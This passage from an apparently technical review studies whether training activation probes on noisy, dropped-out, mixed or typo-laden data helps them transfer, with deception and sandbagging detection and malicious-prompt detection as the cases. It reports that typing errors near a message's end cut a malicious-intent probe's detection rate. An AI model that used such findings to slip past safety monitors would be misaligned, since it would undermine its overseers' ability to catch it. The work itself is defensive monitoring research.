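Adding equal noise to both features moves the probe's weight away from the feature that varies less within each class and towards the one that varies more. Adding 4 to a variance of 0.25 multiplies it by 17, while adding 4 to a variance of 9 multiplies it by only about 1.4. This rescues the probe in case B, where the confounder is the steadier feature, as a fixed phrase in every deceptive prompt would be. It ruins the probe in case A, where the confounder is large and variable, as reply length might be.

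Adding noise to the confounder alone improves transfer in case A and would also do so in case B, but it requires knowing where the confounder is. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) develops this idea in a linear regression model with robust and spurious features. It argues for randomizing the spurious features specifically and uses the model to show the shortcomings of generic augmentation.

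Validating on the training distribution doesn't help a developer find the right noise. In both cases the noiseless probe has the highest AUROC on data like the training data, though only by a thousandth, so a developer who tuned the noise on held-out examples from the same datasets would choose none. With few training examples, some equal noise might score higher, but only because it reduces overfitting, and the developer would learn little about the confounder from that.

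The effect of the noise also depends on the units of the activations. Researchers often standardize activations first, dividing each entry by its standard deviation over the whole training set. Adding equal noise to the standardized features then amounts to adding more noise to the original features with a larger spread. However much of this noise was added, the test AUROC would not fall below 0.75 in case A or rise above 0.30 in case B, so standardizing would remove most of the benefit in case B. Two experiments that both add "Gaussian noise of size 1" can therefore change the original activations in quite different ways.

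### Unlimited noise deletes a direction

As the noise on a feature grows, the feature's weight aᵢ/(vᵢ + sᵢ) shrinks towards zero. Noise along any other direction in the activations has the same effect on the probe's weight in that direction. If all the noise lies along a unit vector c with variance s², the penalty is ½ p(1 − p) s²(w·c)². When s is unlimited, the loss is finite only if w·c = 0, in which case the probe's score does not depend on how far an activation lies along c.

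A developer can get the same result without noise by projecting the direction out of every activation h:

h′ = h − (h·c)c

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this operation to test which directions matter to a model. On a task that asks whether a count is odd or even, removing one direction produced the full drop in accuracy, but on a task with nested brackets, in some layers it took removing a few more. A confounder can also span several directions. If reply length affects two independent features and the noise covers only one, the probe keeps its weight on the other.

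Deleting too much can also remove the real signal. Lee and colleagues removed the direction that joins the average factual activation to the average hallucinated one, and the AUROC fell to 0.499, about chance. Without that direction, the two classes have the same average in the training data, so a linear discriminant can't separate them. Any confounder that contributes to the difference between the averages therefore shares that direction with the real signal, and adding noise along it destroys both.

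### Searching for the directions that transfer

Keeping a few directions in the activations and dropping the rest is equivalent to adding unlimited noise to the rest. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* can therefore serve as a test of how much adding noise to the right directions could help, although it adds no noise itself. As the previous section described, a search guided by target labels found small subsets of principal components on which a probe trained on roleplay data transferred much better.

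After discarding ambiguous responses, the researchers had a small training set of 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses. They averaged the activations at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B over each response, standardized them, and kept the 100 principal components with the most variance. The search stopped when no remaining component raised the AUROC on the target dataset by more than 0.001. The researchers scored each selection on a fifth of the target data that the search had not used.

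They then tried some simpler rules for choosing components:

- The components with the most variance did as well as the search on the easier insider-trading dataset, where the ordinary probe already did well, but fell far behind on the other two.
- The components on which the roleplay probe put the most weight transferred about as well as the full activation, so they gave no improvement.
- The components that best separated the classes in the target data worked well for the harder insider-trading dataset. On sandbagging they gave an AUROC below 0.5, even though choosing them required target labels.

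The probe fails on sandbagging even though those components separate honest from deceptive responses there. This may be because it learned its weights from roleplaying, and a component can be informative in both datasets but with opposite signs, like the flipped confounder in the two-feature example.

These results are evidence against using equal noise. The nine components with the most weight in the roleplay probe were all among the twelve with the most variance. Equal noise damages high-variance components least, so it would probably shift even more of the probe's weight onto them, and the study found that high variance was a poor guide to transfer on the two harder datasets. This resembles case A, but nobody has tested the prediction by adding the noise.

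The researchers also found a way to choose components without target labels. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They then trained the probe on the 19 components that scored 6, the highest score any component received, in each of two runs.

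| Target dataset | Full activation | 19 components chosen without target labels | Search using target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, writing a report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Descriptions of the training data alone therefore recovered 78% of the search's gain on one dataset and 25% on the other. Two components that the search chose for both datasets give some idea of why. One contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, which could plausibly occur in any kind of deception, and GPT-5-mini gave it a 6. The other contrasted talk of illness and medical leave with talk of project status, and got a 3 even though the search had chosen it, so the ratings are only a rough guide.

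A probe trained on the 19 selected components beat both a probe trained on the 19 with the most variance and one trained on the remaining 81. The study did not test random sets of 19, so some of the gain might come from using fewer components. It also used only one model, one training dataset and one layer. Still, it is the best evidence that selectively deleting information from activations can improve a deception probe's transfer, and at least some of the gain came from choosing which information to delete.

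### What experiments say about noise, dropout and mixup

No published experiment appears to have added Gaussian noise, dropout or mixup to the activations used to train a language-model probe and then measured transfer against a matched control. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) notes that, for neural networks in general, researchers have closely studied changes to inputs but have not systematically studied changes to hidden activations. The available evidence is indirect and comes from probes with related penalties and from experiments that added noise while training whole networks.

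#### Equal noise

The closest evidence on probes comes from Lee and colleagues, who compared several linear methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of factual and hallucinated text. Two of the methods correspond to particular amounts of equal noise. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis adds the same amount to the variance in every direction, as equal noise does in the formula aᵢ/(vᵢ + sᵢ). Projecting onto the difference between the class averages uses the weights aᵢ, and the formula's weights become proportional to these as the equal noise grows without limit.

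| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a tuned L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Shrinkage linear discriminant | 0.920 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.834 |

A moderate penalty helped and the extreme one hurt, as the theory predicts. The size of the benefit is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives 0.950 for logistic regression without a penalty. The tests also used held-out examples from the training datasets, so they show how equal noise might affect overfitting but don't measure transfer to other datasets.

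The same paper's results on transfer are discouraging. Lee and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, to compare the difference between class averages across datasets. The similarity averaged 0.849 between two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different categories of question, but only 0.116 between different datasets. In a small pilot, a direction fitted to ready-made answers scored 0.477, no better than guessing, on answers the model had generated itself. Adding more equal noise brings the probe closer to the difference between the training set's own averages, so it can't fix the mismatch if that direction is nearly at right angles to the one needed on another dataset.

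*Navigating Noise* tested Gaussian activation noise directly, but in image classifiers and while training the whole network. The table gives the error (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) on ordinary and shifted test images for three standard datasets.

| Training | SVHN, ordinary / shifted | CIFAR-100, ordinary / shifted | TinyImageNet, ordinary / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.23 / 0.41 | 1.83 / 2.69 | 2.72 / 3.86 |
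| Gaussian noise on activations | 0.23 / 0.41 | 1.78 / 2.59 | 2.72 / 3.84 |
| Weak augmentation of the images | 0.23 / 0.48 | 1.09 / 2.36 | 1.84 / 3.28 |

*Navigating Noise* (2023) thus comes close to a null result for activation noise. Altering the images helped far more on two of the datasets, although it increased the error on shifted SVHN images. For this test, the researchers reused noise settings from another network design, so better-tuned noise might have helped more.

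*On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) reports a more positive result from training networks to keep their activations close to a normal distribution while adding Gaussian noise to them. The combination improved generalization and made the networks more robust to random disturbances. But a network in training can reorganize its activations so that noise does less damage. A probe is trained on the activations of a fixed model, so benefits that depend on this reorganization won't carry over.

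*Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (2022) describes linear probes trained on fixed image networks, with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.25) added to the probes' training images. The aim was to certify that small changes to an image would not change the probe's answer. That guarantee does not extend to new kinds of data. The noise was also added to the images rather than the activations, so the network transformed it before it reached the probe.

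A typo also adds a kind of noise to the activations the probe reads. David and colleagues found that it rotates the activation vector at the misspelled token by 43° to 56° on average but hardly changes the vector's length.

#### Dropout

Dropout sets each entry of the activation to zero with some probability q and divides the surviving entries by 1 − q, so that the average stays the same. Wager and colleagues showed that for logistic regression the resulting penalty is approximately

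½ · q/(1 − q) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ² wⱼ²

where i runs over the examples and j over the entries. The difference from equal noise is the factor xᵢⱼ². An entry that is zero in an example adds nothing to the penalty there, so a probe can afford a large weight on an entry that is rarely active but very informative when it is.

They tested this in a simulation with 50 informative features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. With 75 training examples, a model trained with dropout correctly classified 73% of the test examples that contained an informative feature, compared with 66% for a model trained with an L2 penalty. Accuracy over all test examples was 55% with dropout and 53% with the L2 penalty.

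Entries in ordinary language-model activations are rarely exactly zero. After standardizing, xᵢⱼ² averages 1 for every entry, so dropout acts much like an L2 penalty. Dropout might help more with probes that use sparse features, most of which are zero for any given text.

*Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) proves that dropout protects against shifts in which the new data are the training data with entries multiplied by random factors. There is no reason to expect the move from short roleplays to insider-trading reports to take that form, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

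Experiments have given mixed results. *PLACE dropout* (2021) trained image networks on some visual domains and tested them on others. Dropout, which randomly deletes activations, improved accuracy when applied to any one of the first three blocks of layers but lowered it when applied to the fourth, next to the prediction layer. The suggested explanation is that late activations mostly carry information about the label, so deleting them removes information the classifier needs. A probe is also a prediction layer, and its input is more like the activations in the fourth block than those in the first.

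Lee and colleagues trained a small neural network with dropout of 0.3 as a probe, and its AUROC stayed within 0.002 of the L2-regularized linear probe's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This is at most weak evidence that dropout has no effect on generalization, because the network differed from the linear probe in more than its dropout and the test data came from the training datasets. Theory is also less of a guide for such networks. The dropout penalty is always positive for a linear probe, but *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) shows that it can be negative in deeper networks, where a higher dropout rate doesn't always increase it.

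#### Mixup

Mixup creates new examples by taking weighted averages of pairs of existing ones and their labels. With a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, the new activation is λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and the new label is λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂. Words can't be meaningfully averaged, so researchers who use mixup on text apply it to embeddings or hidden states, as the review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Mixup is therefore easy to use with stored activations.

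Mixup seems unlikely to remove confounders, because every mixed example preserves the link between the confounder and the label. In case A, the confounder averages 3 in deceptive replies and −3 in honest ones. An even mix of the two has an average confounder value of 0 and a label of one half, which is what a probe relying on the confounder would predict. Mixup might still reduce overfitting, but a matched L2 penalty could do that too.

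### Corrupting the labels

A developer could instead flip some of the labels at random. With balanced classes and enough data, this doesn't change the direction that a linear discriminant learns. Flipping a fraction f of the labels multiplies the distance between the class averages by 1 − 2f and increases the variance only along the line that joins them. Neither change affects the ratios between the weights. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the test AUROC would still be 0.97 in case A and near 0 in case B. With limited data, wrong labels make the weights less accurate.

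Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a small number of active features, make probes more tolerant of wrong training labels. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels in 113 datasets, trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, and tested them against the original labels. On average, probes using sparse autoencoders did no better than logistic regression on the raw activations at any level of label noise.

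Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, later reported the opposite from a project on detecting personal information. Probes built on sparse autoencoders did better than other methods under label noise, and also when trained on synthetic data and applied to real data. The disagreement is about which probe works best when the data already contains wrong labels. Neither experiment tested whether adding wrong labels improves transfer, and the calculation gives no reason to expect that it would.

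## What image and text classifiers showed about corrupted training data

Researchers trained image and text classifiers on degraded data long before they trained activation probes on it. Much of this work belongs to domain generalization, the study of how to train a classifier on several sources of data, called domains, so that it works on a source absent from its training data. The domains might be hospitals, cameras or drawing styles. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test has the same design, with datasets of prompts as the domains.

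### Ways to train on several sources

Suppose there are K training domains and a classifier's average loss on domain d is R_d. The obvious method is to pool the domains and minimize the average loss,

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K)/K

which researchers call empirical risk minimization. Worst-group training minimizes the largest of the K losses instead, by giving more weight to whichever domains have the most error. Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which the same linear classifier is the best one in every domain. Augmentation can keep the average loss as its goal and change the data.

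Suppose there are two balanced datasets of equal size for a deception probe, each with the same two yes-or-no features. One is a genuine cue that agrees with the label 80% of the time in both datasets. The other is reply length, a confounder that agrees with the label 90% of the time in dataset A and 70% in dataset B. If the features are independent within each class and coded as +1 or −1, the best weight for a feature that agrees with the label a fraction q of the time is log(q/(1 − q)).

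| Method | Weight on the genuine cue | Weight on reply length |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Worst-group training | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 1.39 | 0 |
| Pooling, with reply length randomized | 1.39 | 0 |

In the pooled data, reply length agrees with the label 80% of the time, so it looks as good as the genuine cue. Worst-group training fits dataset B, where length is less reliable, so it reduces the weight on length without removing it. The best weight on length is 2.20 in dataset A and 0.85 in dataset B, so invariant risk minimization can't use both features as they stand, but it can use the genuine cue alone. This method doesn't require anyone to name the confounder, but the confounder's agreement with the label must vary between the training datasets. If length had agreed with the label 80% of the time in both, the method would have kept it. Augmentation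 would still work in that case if the developer had thought of reply length.

### Pooling did as well as the alternatives

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether the more elaborate methods do better in practice. It ran nine methods on seven image datasets, each divided into domains, and held out one domain at a time. It tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and held-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. It also compared three ways of choosing among the 20: by accuracy on examples set aside from the training domains, on a training domain left out for the purpose, and on the test domain itself. The last was included only as a reference, since a real developer has no labelled data from the test domain.

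| Method | Tuned on training domains | Tuned on a left-out training domain | Tuned on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Worst-group training | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup between domains | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| CORAL, which matches feature averages and covariances across domains | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

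No method beat pooling by more than one point on average, however the researchers tuned it. Invariant risk minimization did much better than pooling on images of coloured digits, where the correlation between colour and label differs across domains, but only when the researchers tuned both on the test domain. It then scored 70.2% and pooling 58.5%. When they tuned on the training domains, it scored 51.8% and pooling 52.0%. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that this happens because the misleading correlation also holds in the validation data, so settings that exploit it score better in validation. Tuning activation noise has the same problem.

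The pooled networks, like all the other methods, also trained on augmented images for the five datasets that weren't made of digits. These images were randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured, and a tenth were turned grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that augmentation was one reason their pooled networks outperformed earlier published results. They described it as "feature removal", which should help if it happens to remove the correlations that change from domain to domain.

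*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still calls this result pivotal and gives it as the reason for a similar comparison on multimodal data. Fomin's experiments with probes support it, since none of his seven remedies helped much. A new training recipe for probes is therefore worth its extra complexity only if it beats well-tuned pooling.

### Training on one corruption and testing on another

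The most direct precedent for degrading a probe's training data is work on corrupted images, where early results were poor. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* describes a standard image network trained from scratch to sort pictures into 16 categories, so chance accuracy was about 6%. A version trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on images with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

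Training on more kinds of distortion didn't fix this. The researchers trained two more networks, one on every distortion except uniform noise and the other on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on all eight conditions they had trained on, but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%, so the images still contained enough information to classify them.

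Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a much better result from plain Gaussian noise. They started with a network that already classified clean images well, added noise to half of the images in each training batch, and tuned the amount of noise. They tested it on ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression. The table gives accuracy and includes, for comparison, AugMix, which mixes chains of varied image changes.

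| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | Corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, one tuned level | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian noise, five weaker levels | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

About half of the apparent gain comes from testing on noise after training on noise. The remaining 4.8 points are transfer to other corruptions, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Rusak and colleagues attribute the earlier failure mainly to much heavier noise, though their own network also had the advantages of starting pretrained and seeing clean images in every batch. They compared noise levels by accuracy on ImageNet-C, so a developer who couldn't see the test corruptions might have picked a worse level. The lesson for probes is to try several strengths of degradation and keep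 some clean examples before ruling a degradation out.

Blurred and snowy versions of the same photographs are still artificial. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether robustness to artificial corruption carries over to new photographs that nobody has altered. They evaluated 204 networks in 213 test conditions. Better networks tend to do better everywhere, so they measured what they call effective robustness:

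ρ = (accuracy on the new data) − (accuracy expected from the network's score on the standard test)

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to ordinary networks. A training method that raises accuracy on both tests but keeps the network on that curve has a ρ of zero, because the network is no more robust than the curve predicts.

Robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs gathered to reproduce the original test set. Only larger and more varied training sets helped on several natural shifts, and even the best network reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. More data did not always help, since one network trained on 300 times the usual amount had a slightly negative ρ.

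One exception was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. On this dataset, a network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that distort training images, had a ρ of 11.2 points. Distorting texture and colour plausibly resembles the change from a photograph to a painting, whereas the difference between two collections of photographs is harder to imitate. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. However, Taori and colleagues found that although accuracy on blurred or brightened images was a relatively good predictor of this robustness, training on such images gave no substantial robustness to new datasets.

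Rusak and colleagues showed that the second of the three steps described earlier is possible with careful tuning, but Taori and colleagues found that success at the second step is a poor predictor of success at the third. A deception probe that withstands unseen typos could therefore still fail on an unseen kind of lie.

### Editing text so that the label changes

Text researchers tried a different way to break the correlation between confounders and labels. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite negative movie reviews as positive ones, and the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. This differs from degradation because it changes the label. Everything the workers leave alone then appears once with each label. If a negative review of a horror film becomes a positive review of the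 same film, the word "horror" no longer predicts the label.

They then compared classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on 1,700 originals plus their 1,700 revisions. The classifiers included a linear one that used word frequencies and a fine-tuned version of BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Test data | Linear, originals only | Linear, with revisions | BERT, originals only | BERT, with revisions |
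|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original movie reviews | 85.1% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Revised movie reviews | 54.3% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 74.7% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter | 61.2% | 66.5% | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

With the number of training examples held equal, the revisions lowered accuracy on ordinary movie reviews by a point or two and raised it on all three new sources. The linear classifier is more similar to a probe, and its 54.3% accuracy on revised reviews shows that it had relied heavily on words that correlated with the sentiment but didn't express it.

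The method did less well on natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited examples were no better than the same number of ordinary ones and sometimes made models less robust to deliberately difficult tests.

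*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why this can happen. For example, the statement "two children are eating" follows from a description of two children eating pizza. An editor can turn it into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears with both labels, as a confounder would, so the classifier learns to ignore "two" and will miss the contradiction in a test example that says "three children are eating".

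They proved a version of this for a linear classifier. When editors change only some of the genuine features, the best linear fit gives zero weight to the confounder and to the genuine features left unedited. Suppose the genuine features together separate the classes as well as the confounder does. If the edited ones account for less than half of that separation (measured by squared distance between class averages), the classifier is further from the ideal one than a classifier trained on unedited data.

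The same thing happened with real edits. Joshi and He sorted the edited examples by type, trained a language model on 1,400 examples at a time, and tested it on other types.

| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

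Training on one kind of edit improved accuracy on that kind and reduced it elsewhere. Using more kinds of edit, while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, improved accuracy on a separate dataset. The advantage over ordinary examples disappeared beyond about 2,000 training examples and depended on the model. With edited data, BERT's accuracy on the separate dataset rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, while the accuracy of RoBERTa, a model pretrained on more text, fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. The editing also strengthened an existing confounder. Workers often made contradictions by adding "not", so the model learned to associate "not" with contradiction, and its accuracy on a test of this association fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

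Later work tried to generate more varied examples automatically. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make looser, larger rewrites of reviews, which worked better than the human edits in some settings. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used grammar rules to change a sentence's tense, add "may" or make it passive, and other rules to work out the new label. When one sentence of a pair was moved to the future and the other to the past, RoBERTa's accuracy was 5%. After training on examples made by the rules, its accuracy was 99%, and it was between 76% and 98% on combinations of changes that appeared only separately in its training data.

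The 99% score may overstate how well the model transfers, because human experts agreed with only 76% of the labels for changes that were supposed to alter the answer. The model has probably learned the rule that generated the labels, including its mistakes. A probe trained on machine-made degradations could do the same, and only a test on labels from another source would reveal it.

### Which features an augmentation should change

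A causal account of augmentation helps explain these mixed results. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) treats an augmentation as a simulated experiment. Ideally, a researcher would change the domain each example came from while keeping everything the label affects. That is impossible with data already collected, but altering an image's colours can imitate it, provided the label does not influence the altered features. The paper's method trains a classifier to recognize the domain, then selects the augmentations that make this harder.

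Fomin's classifier, which identifies the dataset a prompt came from, could serve the same purpose for probes. A developer could rerun it on misspelled, paraphrased and shortened prompts to see which change best hides the source. But hiding the source completely can be a mistake. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* explains why by dividing features into four kinds, illustrated here with a classifier that identifies animals in photographs from fixed cameras.

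| | Similar in every domain | Differs between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Helps in new domains | The animal's appearance | The habitat |
| Doesn't help in new domains | Which way the animal faces | The exact trees in the background |

Generic augmentation, such as flipping images, changes which way the animal faces. Augmentation that aims for full invariance changes everything in the right-hand column, including habitat. Targeted augmentation changes only the incidental background. The paper tested this by cutting animals out of their photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds, taken either from the whole training set or only from cameras that had also recorded the same species. A similar experiment moved birdsong into other recordings, made either anywhere or only in the same region. The scores below are macro F1, which counts rare and common species equally, measured on new cameras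 and microphones.

| Training | Animals | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Only backgrounds that fit the species or region | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Even the version that ignored habitat helped, though preserving habitat helped more. On tissue slides from different hospitals, randomly varying the stain colour raised accuracy at a new hospital to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative. This required knowing that stain colour was the confounder and how to change it without altering the cells.

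The paper's linear model also shows why a generic degradation may do nothing at all. Let D be the number of training domains, p the number of features that differ between domains, and C the extra error from ignoring all of those features. With unlimited examples from each domain, and D smaller than p, the average extra error without augmentation is at least

C(1 − D/p)

Generic augmentation leaves this bound unchanged because it adds examples without adding domains. Full invariance gives an extra error of exactly C, however many domains there are. With 17 training datasets, as in Fomin's leave-one-out rounds, and the 505 domain-dependent features of the paper's simulation, the bound is 0.97C. Targeted augmentation removes the misleading features, so the extra error shrinks towards zero as domains are added. In the simulation, generic augmentation helped when examples were scarce, but much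 less than targeted augmentation did. The bound is for linear regression with randomly drawn domains, so it shouldn't be used to predict how probes will perform. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025), for example, still uses the four-way division of features.

This may explain Fomin's odd result that removing the directions that identified datasets slightly lowered accuracy on new datasets. Some of those directions may, like habitat, carry useful information. For example, a prompt's appearance in a software tool's output identifies its dataset, but real attacks also occur there.

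Based on the causal account, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and Hovy, 2020) proposed that adding noise to the features that determine the label should hurt performance everywhere, while adding noise to other features should help on new domains relative to familiar ones. Joshi and He cite evidence from this line of work that scrambling the words editors had changed did more damage than scrambling other words. Random typos affect both kinds of word, so they could help or hurt transfer. If only a few words in a long prompt determine the label, a developer might do better to leave those words intact and misspell the rest.

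### What changes when only the probe learns

Most of the networks in these experiments could adapt their features to the corruption, but a probe has to use the features of a fixed model. If a true statement and a false one have the same activation once a typo is added to each, a probe can't distinguish them however much it is trained on typos, whereas a fine-tuned model might learn to handle the typo. Augmentation can only change which of the model's existing features a probe relies on.

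Suppose that typos move activations in 100 independent directions out of 4,096. A linear probe that gives those directions no weight is unaffected by typos and still has 3,996 others to use. It loses little accuracy if most of the signal lies in the others, but a lot if typos disturb the directions that carry the signal. A probe with a hidden layer can combine features in more complicated ways, but it is also limited to the information in the activations it reads.

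*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) fitted linear classifiers, much like activation probes, to features from large pretrained vision models. It tested them on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. With features from the largest of three CLIP models, training on the other styles pooled together averaged 98.6% accuracy on the held-out style. A method that also used a description of each style scored the same, and it was only 0.09 points better on a smaller CLIP model. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached 85.7% on PACS by pooling the data and training the whole network. Better features appear to have raised accuracy far more than better training methods have.

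Some of that improvement may be illusory. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that data leakage often compromises such tests, because a model pretrained on a vast collection of images may already have been trained on images from the supposedly new domain. For typos and writing styles, the same exposure would help. Language models are trained on a great deal of misspelled and informal text, so their activations may already contain features that survive it, though training a probe only on clean text would not favor those features. Language models have been trained on far fewer examples of their own deception, so the features a probe needs to detect it may be weaker or missing.

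## Training on typos and other typing errors

*Latent Undertow*, by David and colleagues, is the most direct test of degraded text in probe training. The researchers added typing errors to the training prompts of a probe for malicious intent. Retraining recovered about 70% of the detection lost to typing errors, while reading the activations a few tokens later recovered almost all of it. They did not test whether the retrained probe works better on new datasets, so the experiment does not show whether training on typos improves transfer.

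All three authors work at Zenity, a company that secures AI agents. Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't* presents the same work to readers who "build or buy security for AI agents". The probe results come only from the last layer of one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

### What a typo does to the activations

David and colleagues first measured how typos change the activations of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They took 100 ordinary prompts, replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, and compared the activations before and after. As mentioned earlier, the activation at the misspelled token turned by an average of 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer.

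When an activation of length R turns through an angle θ, its tip moves a distance of

2R sin(θ/2)

A linear probe's score can change by at most the distance the activation moves times the length of w. A turn of 50° moves it 0.85R. The activations of two different prompts are 34.6° apart on average at the last token, or 0.59R, so one wrong letter can move an activation further than switching to a different prompt does on average. Changing "France" to "Crance" in a question about the country's capital turned the activation at the readout position by 44.2°, even though Llama still answered correctly.

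The turn shrinks quickly after the typo, to less than 15% of its original size about ten tokens later. A typo early in a long message therefore barely affects a probe that reads only the last token, but one at the end can affect it badly. The table gives the average turn at the message's last token in Llama's last layer.

| Edit | Tokens between the edit and the readout | Turn at the last token |
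|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° |
| Question mark changed to a full stop | 1 | 7.9° |
| Question mark changed to a slash | 1 | 26.4° |

The effects of multiple typos add up. After a second typo, the effect on the following tokens was 1.6 to 2 times as large as after the first alone.

The model may understand a misspelled prompt because it partly repairs the typos. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word. They looked for neurons that were more active on misspelled definitions than on correct ones, including correct ones split into the same number of tokens. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly to typos lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%,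 while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Accuracy on correct definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than repair typos. Such repair could explain why a typo disturbs the tokens after it less than its own tokens, but neither experiment tested that.

### How much detection the probe lost

For the main experiment, David and colleagues collected 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. About a third were malicious, including requests for harmful content, scams and prompt injections (instructions planted to hijack a model). The rest were harmless, such as emails, coding questions and customer-support messages. The team trained a linear probe on the last token of each clean prompt and tested it by cross-validation on the same datasets.

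They then added up to five typing errors (3.3 on average) to each test message, mostly near its end. This lowered the detection rate at 1% false alarms from 97.4% to 85.4%, the drop described earlier, but hardly changed AUROC. At 5% false alarms, the detection rate fell by only 2.8 points.

The damage was concentrated in a minority of prompts. The median malicious prompt kept almost the same score, but the worst-affected 5% lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some harmless prompts scored higher, with the top 5% gaining at least 0.185. Resetting the threshold can't undo this, because the two classes now overlap more. The 85.4% figure applies after a developer has reset the threshold so that only 1% of misspelled harmless prompts cause a false alarm.

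A more powerful classifier didn't help either. A small neural network that read the same token lost 12.5 points, about as many as the linear probe.

### Retraining on typing errors

Some developers already train safety classifiers on misspelled text. *AprielGuard* (2025), for example, describes a language model that screens prompts, with typos, character noise, paraphrases and reordered sentences in its training data. Because the changes come together, its performance can't reveal what the typos contribute. The experiment by David and colleagues isolates typing errors, and its recipe is simple:

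1. For each training message, turn each of four kinds of edit on with probability one half, making sure that at least one is on.
2. Make those edits and run the model on the altered message to get a new activation.
3. Train the same linear probe on the new activations with the original labels.

The edits used in training were similar to those in the test, but not identical.

| Edit | Training | Test |
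|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring-key typo in the last word | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbouring-key typo at least three words earlier | No | Yes |
| Capital letter just before punctuation | Yes | Yes |
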